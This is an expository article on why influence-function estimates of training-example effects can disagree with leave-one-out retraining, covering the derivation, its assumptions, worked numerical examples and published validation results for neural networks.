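# Why influence-function estimates can disagree with actual retraining

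## What an influence function computes and what it assumes

An influence function is a first-order estimate of how a trained model changes when the weight of one training example changes slightly. It can be used to predict how the model's loss on a test case would change if one training example were deleted and the model were retrained. Measuring this directly for every example in a dataset of 50,000 would take 50,000 training runs. The influence function avoids these runs by using linear algebra on the model that has already been trained.

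People use the estimates to trace a prediction to the training examples behind it, to find mislabelled or poisoned data, and to decide which data to keep. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) cites an application to language models with 52 billion parameters. Many of these uses assume that the estimates predict the effect of retraining. For example, someone who deletes the hundred worst-scoring examples and retrains expects a better model, but may not get one if the scores disagree with retraining.

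Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad data points cannot ruin. Frank Hampel's 1974 paper on the "influence curve" described how an estimator responds to a tiny amount of contamination at a given point. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, built a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit, and a book by Cook and Weisberg (1982), *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, is the usual citation for the formula below. Datasets were tiny then; one of Cook and Weisberg's examples had 24 points and 10 parameters. Apart from some work on kernel methods, machine-learning researchers made little use of the technique until Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to apply it to models with thousands of parameters or more.

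### Training as minimisation

Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each training example i, a loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how badly the model does on that example, for instance by the squared difference between its output and the right answer. Training on n examples looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)]

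Call the minimiser θ̂. If the training objective includes a penalty on large parameters (regularisation), the penalty counts as part of each ℓᵢ.

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, one per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and it is zero at a minimum. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives, with a row and a column for every parameter. It describes the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The loss curves sharply upwards along a direction with a large positive eigenvalue, has no curvature where the eigenvalue is zero, and curves downwards where it is negative.

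The Hessian of a convex loss has no negative eigenvalues anywhere. A strictly convex loss also has at most one lowest point. Logistic regression with a squared penalty on its parameters has a strictly convex loss, but neural networks generally do not.

Leave-one-out retraining means removing example k, training again on the remaining n − 1 examples, and measuring the difference. It is the usual ground truth for influence estimates.

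### Deriving the formula

Deleting an example is an all-or-nothing change, and there is no derivative to take of that. The derivation therefore makes the change gradual. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, subtract from the average loss an amount ε of the loss on example k:

L(θ) − ε ℓₖ(θ)

At ε = 0 this is the original objective. At ε = 1/n example k's term cancels, leaving the loss on the other n − 1 examples, up to a constant factor that does not move the minimum. Let θ(ε) be the minimiser for a given ε. Then θ(0) = θ̂, and θ(1/n) gives the parameters that leave-one-out retraining should produce.

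At a minimum the gradient is zero, so every point on this curve satisfies the optimality condition

∇L(θ(ε)) − ε ∇ℓₖ(θ(ε)) = 0

We next differentiate this condition with respect to ε, which requires θ(ε) to be a smooth function of ε. The implicit function theorem gives conditions that guarantee this. Suppose a system of equations F(ε, θ) = 0, with as many equations as unknowns in θ, holds at some point, and the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to θ is invertible there. Then near that point exactly one smooth curve θ(ε) satisfies the system. Here F is the left-hand side of the optimality condition, the point is (0, θ̂), and the matrix is the Hessian H of the average loss at θ̂.

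Differentiating with the chain rule gives

[∇²L(θ(ε)) − ε ∇²ℓₖ(θ(ε))] × θ′(ε) − ∇ℓₖ(θ(ε)) = 0

where ∇² stands for the matrix of second derivatives. At ε = 0 the second term in the square brackets vanishes, which leaves H θ′(0) = ∇ℓₖ(θ̂), or

θ′(0) = H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ̂)

Mlodozeniec and colleagues call this derivative the response. The gradient of ℓₖ points towards parameters with higher loss on example k, and removing that example shifts the model's parameters that way. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move in each direction. They move further in directions where the loss curves less, because the same movement there raises the loss on the remaining examples less.

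To get from a rate of change to an actual change, follow the tangent line from ε = 0 to ε = 1/n:

θ(1/n) ≈ θ̂ + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ̂)

One more application of the chain rule converts the shift in parameters into a shift in whatever quantity is of interest. With f(θ) for the loss on a test example,

predicted change in f on removing example k = (1/n) × ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓₖ(θ̂)

where the ᵀ turns the test gradient into a row, so that the product is a single number. A positive number means that the test loss would rise without example k, so the example was helping. Koh and Liang increase the weight of the example where Bae and colleagues reduce it. Their version therefore carries a minus sign and sets ε = −1/n for a removal, and the prediction comes out the same.

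### Five numbers

The smallest useful case is estimating a mean. The data are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, the only parameter is θ, and the loss for a data point x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ̂ = 1. Each loss has second derivative 1, so the Hessian is 1.

We now remove the 2. The gradient of its loss at θ̂ is 1 − 2 = −1, so the formula predicts that the estimate will change by (1/5) × 1 × (−1) = −0.2. The mean of the remaining four numbers is 0.75, so the actual change is −0.25.

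Every condition that one could ask of the loss holds here, and the prediction is still off by a fifth. The whole curve is easy to write down in this case:

θ(ε) = 1 − ε/(1 − ε)

Its slope at ε = 0 is −1, as the formula has it, but the curve steepens as ε grows. The reason is that removing the 2 takes away its share of the curvature along with its pull. By the end of the path the objective has second derivative 0.8, while the formula uses 1 throughout, and −0.2 divided by 0.8 is exactly −0.25. (Linear regression has an exact correction of the same form.)

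Predicting the change in a test loss adds a second approximation. Suppose the test point is 0, with loss ½θ². The loss starts at 0.5 and has gradient 1, so the formula again predicts a change of −0.2. The true change is ½ × 0.75² − 0.5, or about −0.219. The loss prediction is more accurate than the parameter prediction only because two errors partly cancel. The formula understates how far the estimate moves, but treating the curved loss as a straight line overstates how much the loss falls.

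### What the derivation needs

The derivation used six conditions, and each of them licenses a particular step.

1. A unique minimum licenses reading θ(1/n) as the parameters that retraining would find. The derivative itself needs less. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe it as a common misconception that influence functions apply only to convex losses: at a strict local minimum with an invertible Hessian the formula still holds, and it predicts how that particular minimum shifts. Retraining from scratch may end up in a different one.

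2. An invertible Hessian licenses both the implicit function theorem and the division by H. A singular Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue and no inverse, so along the corresponding direction the equation for the response has either no solution or infinitely many. A unique minimum is no protection against this, since the function θ⁴ has its only minimum at 0 and no curvature there. The Hessian must also exist, which it does not at a kink in the loss. The common remedy for a singular Hessian is damping, which means adding a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting.

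3. Parameters exactly at the minimum license starting the curve from the trained model, because only there does the optimality condition hold at ε = 0. If training stopped early, more training would move the parameters even with the dataset intact, and retraining then mixes that movement with the effect of the removal.

4. A small perturbation licenses following the tangent instead of the curve, once for the parameters and once for the test loss. It also has to be small enough for the curve to exist, since the implicit function theorem guarantees θ(ε) only on some interval around zero, which need not reach as far as 1/n. When every example's loss is strongly convex (curvature above some fixed positive amount in every direction), Bae and colleagues note that the downweighted objective stays strongly convex up to ε = 1/n.

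5. An accurately computed inverse licenses treating the number that comes out of the computer as the value of the formula. Koh and Liang's logistic regression on images of handwritten digits had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries; for a model with a billion parameters the count is 10¹⁸. Forming and inverting the matrix for n examples and p parameters takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, by Koh and Liang's count. For neural networks of any size people approximate the product of H⁻¹ with a gradient, and an error there has nothing to do with whether the calculus was right.

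6. Training that depends only on the data licenses attributing the difference between two models to the missing example. Neural-network training also depends on random starting parameters and on the random order in which examples arrive, so two runs on identical data give two different models. The notation θ̂, as if the dataset determined one set of parameters, already assumes this away.

Logistic regression with a penalty on its parameters closely meets these conditions, except that removing data is a finite change, and its influence estimates track retraining well. An ordinary neural network can violate all six. A report of "poor agreement" alone is then hard to interpret, because an inaccurate inverse Hessian and retraining that reaches a different minimum can produce the same scatter plot but call for different responses.

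### Comparing the prediction with retraining

The retraining used as ground truth can start from different parameters. Cold-start retraining begins again from the original initialisation or a fresh one, while warm-start retraining continues from the already trained parameters with example k left out. When the objective is strongly convex, both reach the same parameters, so the choice doesn't matter. For a neural network, they can reach very different parameters. Bae and colleagues argue that warm starts have the more natural connection to influence functions, since the formula expands around θ̂ and doesn't depend on where training began. Yet someone who asks what the model would have been like without an example usually means a cold start. Published comparisons differ in which they use. Koh and Liang retrained their convolutional network from its trained parameters, while Bae and colleagues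 ran both kinds, using the original initialisation for the cold starts.

Given predicted changes a₁, a₂, … and actual changes b₁, b₂, … for a set of removed examples, the commonest measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation,

r = covariance(a, b) / [standard deviation(a) × standard deviation(b)]

The Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when there is no linear relation. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, with the smallest value in each list replaced by 1, the next by 2 and so on. It depends only on order, so one enormous value cannot dominate it.

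Neither correlation changes if every prediction is too small by the same factor. In the five-number example, removing the points one at a time gives predicted changes in the mean of 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2, against true changes of 0.25, 0.125, 0, −0.125 and −0.25. Every non-zero prediction is a fifth too small, yet both correlations are exactly 1. A high correlation may be enough for choosing which examples to inspect first, but it is less reassuring when the goal is to predict how much the loss will change.

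The third measure removes many examples at a time. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced the linear datamodelling score, or LDS, which Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe as the standard metric in the field. To compute it, draw m random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ of the training data, all containing the same fraction of the examples. Train on each subset and record the model's output on a test case; call the expected output, averaged over the randomness of training, F(Sⱼ). The attribution method predicts the same outputs by adding up one score τᵢ for each example that the subset keeps:

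G(Sⱼ) = sum of τᵢ over the examples i in Sⱼ

LDS = Spearman correlation between [F(S₁), …, F(Sₘ)] and [G(S₁), …, G(Sₘ)]

The reported figure is the average over many test cases. The sum is over the examples kept, so a score that predicts the effect of removing an example must have its sign reversed before it is added. Summing the scores requires no extra assumption for influence functions. The formula is linear in the weights of the training examples, so its prediction for a group is the sum of its predictions for the members.

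In practice, F(Sⱼ) is an estimate, averaged over a few training runs with different random seeds. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets with several seeds for each, and up to 2,000 test cases. Each combination of subset and seed requires a full training run, so most LDS figures come from small models.

The score also differs from leave-one-out retraining in how much data is removed. According to Mlodozeniec and colleagues, Park and colleagues trained on random halves of the data, so the score tests whether a formula derived for an infinitesimal change in one weight can rank the results of deleting half the dataset. This is workable because only the ranking counts. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that rank correlation stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation, so it cannot show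 whether predicted changes have the right magnitude. In the five-number example, keeping only 0 and 0.5 lowers the mean by 0.75, but the formula predicts a fall of 0.3. Its predictions for every other pair are too small by the same factor of 2.5, so the ranking is perfect and the LDS is 1.

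## How well the predictions match retraining in neural networks

In 2017, Koh and Liang compared influence estimates with retraining and found good agreement, even for a small neural network. Within three years, other researchers had found networks where the correlation between the estimates and retraining was close to zero. Nearly all of the networks in these experiments were image classifiers, and most were small. The results cover only the models of 2017 to 2023 and the methods used at the time to invert the Hessian.

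### Close agreement in 2017

Koh and Liang began with penalised logistic regression, which suits the formula, and trained it on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They picked one test image that the model got wrong, computed the influence of every training image on its loss, and kept the 500 with the largest influence, positive or negative. They then retrained the model 500 times, leaving out a different one of these images each time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely, and they report the same pattern for other test images. The paper gives no correlation for this comparison.

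Koh and Liang next tested a convolutional network, which classifies an image by passing small learned filters over it. They used only 2,616 parameters and a tenth of MNIST because they had to retrain the network repeatedly. Even this small network violated several of the conditions behind the formula. Its loss was not convex, and training had not converged after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian had zero or negative eigenvalues, so they added damping of 0.01. They removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn and retrained for 30,000 steps from the trained parameters. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

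Koh and Liang also tested a linear support vector machine trained to tell 1s from 7s. It uses the hinge loss, which falls to zero in a straight line and then stays flat, with a kink where the two parts meet. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so it doesn't indicate how close an example is to the kink, and the formula considerably overestimated the actual changes. When they replaced the hinge with a smooth curve in the influence calculation only, the correlation for the 100 most influential images was 0.95. This matters for neural networks because many have the same kind of kink in their activation functions (the non-linear steps between layers).

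All these checks used the training examples with the largest scores. A set chosen by absolute score can mix strongly helpful examples with strongly harmful ones, and a method can show a high Pearson correlation on such a set by getting only the signs right. The 0.86 correlation is good evidence that the formula found the examples that mattered most to one small network, but much weaker evidence of how well it works for the other examples or for other networks.

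### Weight decay, width and depth

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) examines which other networks the formula works for. "Fragile" means that the accuracy of the estimates changes sharply with choices unrelated to the example removed, such as the width of the network, the strength of the penalty on large parameters, or the test case. A fragile estimate may well be accurate for a particular network, but the user cannot tell without retraining.

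Basu and colleagues ran their cleanest experiment on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, each described by four measurements. A network for such data is small enough that its Hessian can be computed and inverted exactly, so any disagreement with retraining can't come from approximating the Hessian. They trained a network with one hidden layer of five units for 60,000 steps, using the whole dataset at every step to remove the randomness of data order. They then took the test flower with the highest loss and found the most influential one-sixth of the training flowers for it. Leaving out one of these training flowers at a time, they retrained for 7,500 steps from the trained parameters.

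With weight decay, which is a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97. Without it the correlation was 0.508. The Hessian was singular in that case, so they had to add damping of 0.001, and the predicted shifts in the parameters differed greatly in size from the shifts that retraining produced. (Weight decay adds curvature in every direction, which helps to keep the Hessian invertible.)

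Network size seemed to matter too. When Basu and colleagues widened the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units, the correlation between the influence estimates and the retraining results fell from 0.82 to 0.56. It also dropped considerably when they increased the depth to eight layers. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, and they attribute part of the error to this increase in curvature.

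The evidence for weight decay is much stronger than the evidence for width. Each correlation covers only 25 points, a sixth of the 150 flowers, so it is imprecise. The usual rough calculation gives 95% intervals of 0.63 to 0.92 for the first width result and 0.21 to 0.78 for the last, which overlap. The gap between the weight-decay results, 0.97 and 0.508, is too wide for this imprecision to explain.

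Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the fragility of influence functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of width or depth. Regularised networks gave more accurate estimates, as in the earlier work, and the best results came from Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for each parameter instead of a single value. They attributed the earlier work's different finding on network size to its lack of repetition and statistical testing.

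However, Epifano and colleagues didn't copy Basu and colleagues' experiment exactly. They removed the 40 training flowers with the highest loss instead of the most influential ones. More importantly, they computed influence for only the last layer and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers frozen, this amounts to logistic regression on fixed inputs, which is a convex problem however deep the network is. If depth harms the estimates by making the loss less convex, this design would mostly hide the effect. Bae and colleagues also failed to find a depth effect in a different set-up, so the claim that depth itself ruins the estimates has weak support.

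The repeat also doesn't settle whether curvature is the cause. Epifano and colleagues write in their text that the largest eigenvalue rose with width and depth, as in the original, while accuracy did not fall. That would count against the curvature explanation, but in the caption to the same result they report no difference in the eigenvalues.

### Larger image classifiers

Basu and colleagues next rebuilt Koh and Liang's small convolutional network on a tenth of MNIST. With weight decay of 0.001 and the 100 most influential training images, the estimates correlated strongly with retraining for many test images, which confirmed the 2017 result. But among test images with high loss, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.92 down to 0.38. Without weight decay, the estimates were poor for every test image.

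They also removed 100 training images from the 30th percentile of the influence scores, and the correlation dropped markedly. The errors may not have been any larger for these images, because their scores are close together and even small errors can change their order. Still, the drop shows that a good correlation at the top of the ranking is no reason to trust the ranking further down.

The main comparison covered six networks, including a 44,000-parameter version of LeNet, an early convolutional design, and the much deeper VGG13 and ResNet50. Basu and colleagues used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each network, they chose the test images with the highest and the median loss, then retrained with the 40 most influential training images left out one at a time. The table gives a selection of the results, with the Pearson correlation before the Spearman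 correlation in each cell.

| Data | Network | Highest-loss image, with decay | Median-loss image, with decay | Highest-loss image, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small convolutional | 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.41 / 0.35 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.83 / 0.51 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.12 |
| MNIST | VGG13 | 0.34 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.38 / 0.31 |
| MNIST | ResNet50 | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.08 / 0.13 |
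| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.19 / 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG13 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.09 | 0.32 / 0.14 |

Predictions generally match retraining best in the smallest networks and poorly in ResNet50. But several results don't fit the explanation based on depth and weight decay. Three of the five networks tested on CIFAR-10 did better without decay (VGG13, plus VGG14 and ResNet18, which the table leaves out). VGG13 also did far better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, although CIFAR-10's photographs are harder to classify. Basu and colleagues hypothesize that the same network has less spare capacity on harder data, but they say the precise reasons for the variation are hard to establish.

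The choice of test image can matter as much as the choice of network. For LeNet on MNIST, switching from the highest-loss image to the median-loss one cut the Pearson correlation from 0.83 to 0.28, with the trained model unchanged. For VGG13 on CIFAR-10, the correlation hardly changed. Validating the formula on one badly misclassified image would therefore have overstated its accuracy on ordinary images for LeNet, but not for VGG13.

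Some of the stronger results did not replicate. Epifano and colleagues trained LeNet, VGG13 and a small fully connected network ten times each on the image data, again using the highest-loss test image and the 40 most influential training images. Only the small network on MNIST gave a significant Spearman correlation. They describe this as consistent with the earlier results, which is fair for VGG13 on MNIST but hard to reconcile with the earlier Spearman correlations of 0.69 for LeNet and 0.63 for VGG13 on CIFAR-10. They calculated influence using only the last layer, which may explain the difference, but neither paper tests this.

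Basu and colleagues found little agreement between influence estimates and retraining on harder datasets. A ResNet18 trained on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset gave poor correlations for both high-loss and median-loss test images. For ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, they trained a ResNet50 with about 25.5 million parameters and picked two test images at random. They removed each of the 50 most influential photographs in turn and continued training for two more passes through the data. All the correlations were below 0.15. The retraining results were very noisy at this scale, so errors in the influence formula may not fully explain the low correlations.

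### How much the validation can show

The low correlations could come from bad predictions or from a bad test of them, and the design of these experiments makes both possible. One limitation is sampling error. If predicted and actual changes were unrelated, a sample of 40 would still give a Pearson correlation above 0.31 or below -0.31 about one time in twenty. All three ResNet50 values on MNIST lie between those limits, so there is little point in asking why one is higher than another. The improvement of VGG13 on CIFAR-10 without decay, from 0.67 to 0.79, could also be sampling error when taken alone, but LeNet's fall from 0.83 to 0.28 is too large for that explanation. These calculations are only a guide, because they treat the 40 images as a random sample, which they aren't.

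Using one or two test images per network takes little compute, but it makes each result in the table depend on which images were chosen. Basu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report a check with eight test images, two from each of four levels of loss. The correlations were 0.91 (Pearson) and 0.78 (Spearman) for the small network on MNIST, and 0.15 and 0.11 for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100. The contrast between the easiest and hardest cases therefore doesn't depend on a lucky or unlucky choice of image. They report no such check for the cases in the middle of the table.

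Weight decay is a more serious problem. The main comparison used a value of 0.001 for every network trained with decay, but other experiments in the paper show that the best value varies. On the small MNIST network, the correlations began to fall once decay exceeded 0.01. In a deeper network, raising decay from 0.03 to 0.075 improved the Spearman correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. A low score for ResNet50 at 0.001 may therefore reflect its depth, weight decay too weak for a network of that size, or one of its many other differences from LeNet. Basu and colleagues suggest that different networks may need different values.

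The networks in the table were retrained from a warm start for 6% of the original number of steps, following Koh and Liang. A warm start should favour the formula, which makes the low scores for deep networks more surprising. But the run may be too short for the removal to have its full effect, because gradient descent is slowest in the low-curvature directions where the predicted movements are largest.

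Basu and colleagues defend using warm starts instead of retraining from scratch because, in their comparison, the two methods led to similar parameters and correlations. However, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists the warm-start assumption and incomplete convergence as two large contributors to the error of influence functions.

Epifano and colleagues conclude that the validation procedure may cause the fragility of influence estimates. They tracked the test loss during warm-start retraining. On Iris it settled smoothly, but on MNIST it jumped sharply, which they interpreted as the network leaving its original minimum. If so, the measured change includes the effect of that move as well as the effect of removing the example. This is a good reason to doubt that a low correlation measures an error in the derivative. The estimates may still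 be a poor guide to what will happen on retraining, since a network that jumps to another minimum in the experiment may well do so in practice.

They also object to the Spearman correlation. In one of their examples, a network trained on Iris and another trained on MNIST both score about 0.85 in absolute value, although the predictions follow the actual changes on Iris, apart from their scale, and differ markedly from them on MNIST. The objection is correct, but it cannot explain the low scores that led to the claim that influence functions are fragile, because a measure that scores a poor fit highly makes influence functions look better than they are.

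Dataset size also bears on the low scores, as they also point out. The change in weight, 1/n, is about 0.0066 for Iris and about 0.000016 for MNIST, and the true effect shrinks with it. The same amount of retraining noise then hides more of the effect, so correlations can fall on larger datasets even if the derivative is no less accurate.

Epifano and colleagues say they could not determine where or why the procedure breaks down. They argue that, because of the flaws, there is no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate, and they warn against concluding that influence functions are uninformative. This argument is too strong for the Iris result without weight decay, where the correlation was only about 0.5 even though the Hessian was exact and the data order was fixed. The criticism is more convincing for the large image networks, but if the test is unsound there, neither the high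 nor the low correlations are reliable evidence of how accurate the estimates are.

### Scores that change from run to run

All the comparisons so far start with one trained model and test whether its influence scores match the results of retraining. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) instead tests whether training examples keep their scores when the network is trained again on the same data.

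K and Søgaard trained pairs of neural networks to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST and the letter A from B in CoMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters. Each task had about 1,000 training images or fewer, and the networks reached accuracies between 0.95 and 1. The two networks in each pair differed only in the random starting parameters, the order of the data, or the batch size (the number of examples used in each training step). For each of 200 test images, K and Søgaard used the exact inverse Hessian to score every training image's influence under both networks, then correlated the two sets of scores.

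Influence-function scores were almost uncorrelated between networks trained with different starting parameters, data orders or batch sizes. On MNIST the Spearman correlations were 0.014, 0.066 and 0.010 respectively, and on CoMNIST the correlation was never above 0.01. Small changes in the damping also altered the scores a great deal.

Actual leave-one-out retraining was about as unstable as the influence estimates. K and Søgaard retrained from the same starting parameters (a cold start), and the correlations between runs on MNIST were 0.037, 0.046 and 0.116. The instability is therefore weak evidence against influence functions in particular, because if the true effect of removing an image changes from one run to the next, an accurate prediction of it must change too. The experiment measured only agreement between runs, so it doesn't show whether each network's influence scores matched that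 network's own retraining.

That distinction probably explains an apparent conflict with Basu and colleagues, who found that the correlation between predictions and retraining varied little with the starting parameters for the small convolutional network and LeNet. Two networks can each have predictions that fit their own warm-start retraining even when different examples matter in each. Changing the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates) also had a limited effect. Across four optimisers, LeNet averaged a Pearson correlation of 0.72, with a spread of 0.04, and a Spearman correlation of 0.56, with a spread of 0.11.

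Although the correlations were near zero, the top of the two networks' lists overlapped somewhat. For influence functions on MNIST, 26% to 33% of the images in one network's highest-scoring tenth were also in the other's, compared with 10% expected by chance. This overlap is too small for someone who plans to delete particular images and train a new model, but it is consistent with the earlier finding that the formula works best on the examples with the largest scores.

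K and Søgaard tried to stabilise the scores by averaging them over 20 networks. This did not work for influence functions, where two separate averages had a Spearman correlation of −0.004. It did help a simpler method that multiplies the training gradient by the test gradient and omits the Hessian, raising its correlation from 0.604 to 0.749. Simpler methods were generally more stable, but stability does not guarantee accuracy, and some of the most stable methods failed to identify deliberately corrupted training images in the CoMNIST task.

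The instability may also be specific to the quantity measured. *Make Every Example Count* (2023) repeated this kind of test on two text models, LongT5-base and a standard Transformer, changing the batch size, data order and starting parameters together. It measured self-influence, the effect of a training example on the model's loss on that same example, which people use to find mislabelled data. The rankings were considerably more stable than K and Søgaard's. An example that is hard for one network to fit is plausibly hard for another, but its effect on other examples depends more on what each network has learned.

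In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) found that more accurate approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores in small networks trained on 8-by-8 images of digits. This suggests that part of the error in larger networks comes from approximating the Hessian. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models similar to GPT-2 with and without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. The sentences with the highest influence scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

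## Singular Hessians and the effect of damping

The influence formula divides by the curvature of the loss, so the prediction is large when the curvature is small and undefined when it is zero. Basu and colleagues ran into this problem in a network with only five hidden units when they trained it without weight decay. Larger networks have far more flat directions, as well as directions in which the loss curves downwards. Damping can make the Hessian invertible, but it also changes the prediction, sometimes by a factor of ten.

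### Why network Hessians are nearly singular

Take a network with a single output zᵢ(θ) for example i, a target xᵢ and the loss ½(zᵢ − xᵢ)². Differentiating the average loss twice gives a Hessian with two parts:

H = average of ∇zᵢ ∇zᵢᵀ + average of (zᵢ − xᵢ) ∇²zᵢ

Each term in the first average has curvature only along ∇zᵢ, so the average over n examples has curvature in at most n directions. The second average is zero if the network fits every target exactly. In that case, a network with more parameters than examples must have flat directions.

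With K outputs per example, the limit rises to n × K. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a ResNet-9, a small image classifier with 1,972,792 parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so the first average can have curvature in at most 500,000 directions. At least 1.47 million directions are therefore flat before any weight decay. This limit doesn't make every network's Hessian singular. For a network with 25 million parameters trained on ImageNet, which has far more images and classes, the limit is many times the number of parameters.

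Rescaling produces flat directions however much data there is. Many networks use an activation function that passes positive inputs through as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying all the weights going into such a unit by a positive number, and dividing those coming out by the same number, leaves the network's output unchanged. Each hidden unit therefore has a curve of parameter settings with the same loss, and at a minimum the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue along that curve. Weight decay removes this flatness because it penalizes the total size of the weights, which rescaling changes.

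Negative eigenvalues come from the second average, which can have either sign wherever errors remain. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) write in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that neural-network training usually converges to saddle points, where the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. They also cite measurements by Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) in which most of the Hessian's eigenvalues clustered near zero. In their own ResNet experiments on CIFAR-10, the regularisation was of the order of 10⁻⁴, while the most negative eigenvalue was about −5.

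Adding damping of 10⁻⁴ to an eigenvalue of −5 barely changes it. The damping would have to exceed 5 to make the eigenvalue positive, and it would then outweigh the curvature in every direction where the curvature is well below 5, which is most directions if the eigenvalues cluster near zero.

A negative eigenvalue can also make the formula predict movement in the wrong direction. Suppose the loss along one direction is −(5/2)θ², the trained parameter is 0, and the removed example has a gradient of 1. The formula divides by −5 and predicts a shift of −ε/5. The stationary point moves there, but gradient descent on the changed loss, starting from 0, moves in the positive direction and keeps going.

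Small positive eigenvalues also cause trouble, because the inverse magnifies any error in the corresponding directions. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (Li, Li and Chen, 2025) examined the matrix that replaces the Hessian in TRAK, Park and colleagues' attribution method. For a ResNet-18, its largest eigenvalue was more than 10⁵ times its smallest. The paper then bounded how far the scores could move under small changes to the data. When the changes were measured by ordinary distance, the bounds were too wide to guarantee the order of any pair of training examples. With tighter limits on changes along low-variance directions, the bounds guaranteed the order of 68.7% of pairs. These are worst-case bounds, so a pair without a guarantee may still keep its order.

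### A singular Hessian that does no harm

A small change to the five-number example gives it a singular Hessian. The data are still 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, but the prediction is now the product ab of two parameters, as in a network with one hidden unit and no activation function. The loss depends on a and b only through their product, so every point with ab = 1 is a minimum, including (1, 1) and (4, 0.25).

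At any of these minima the Hessian has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), so it equals vvᵀ, where v is the vector (b, a). Its eigenvalues are a² + b² along v and 0 along the curve of minima.

Now remove the 2. The gradient of its loss is (ab − 2) × (b, a) = −v, which has no component along the flat direction. The equation for the response, H θ′ = −v, therefore has infinitely many solutions, because adding any movement along the flat direction leaves H θ′ unchanged. The pseudoinverse, H⁺, picks the shortest solution. It inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero. The gradient of ab is also v, so

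predicted change in ab = (1/5) × vᵀ H⁺ (−v) = −0.2

The prediction is the same as for the ordinary mean, and it holds at every minimum. The true change is still −0.25, and the gap between the predicted and true changes comes entirely from removing a whole example.

Damping makes the prediction depend on which minimum training happened to reach:

damped prediction = −(1/5) × (a² + b²) / (a² + b² + λ)

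With λ = 0.5, this gives −0.16 at (1, 1) and about −0.194 at (4, 0.25). The two models make identical predictions but get different influence scores because 0.5 is larger relative to a curvature of 2 than to a curvature of 16.

No method can give a unique answer for a alone, because after the removal every point with ab = 0.75 is a minimum and a can take any value except zero. The pseudoinverse predicts that a will fall by 0.1 from (1, 1) and by about 0.003 from (4, 0.25). The prediction of 0.1 is fairly close for a warm start with small gradient steps, which would take a from 1 to about 0.87. A cold start could end anywhere on the curve ab = 0.75.

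More generally, the response equation has a solution when the removed example's gradient has no component along the flat directions. If the gradient of the measured quantity has no such component either, all solutions give the same predicted change. A singular Hessian is then harmless, provided the flat directions stay flat after the removal. They do here, because the remaining four numbers still constrain only the product.

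### A singular Hessian that ruins the estimate

Let the average loss be θ⁴/4, with its minimum at 0, and let the removed example have the loss θ. The objective becomes

θ⁴/4 − εθ

and its minimum lies where θ³ = ε, so the true shift is the cube root of ε. The Hessian at 0 is zero and the removed example's gradient is 1. The response equation then reads 0 × θ′ = 1, which has no solution. The graph of the cube root is vertical at ε = 0, so there is no finite slope for the formula to estimate and no first-order influence. The pseudoinverse predicts no movement at all.

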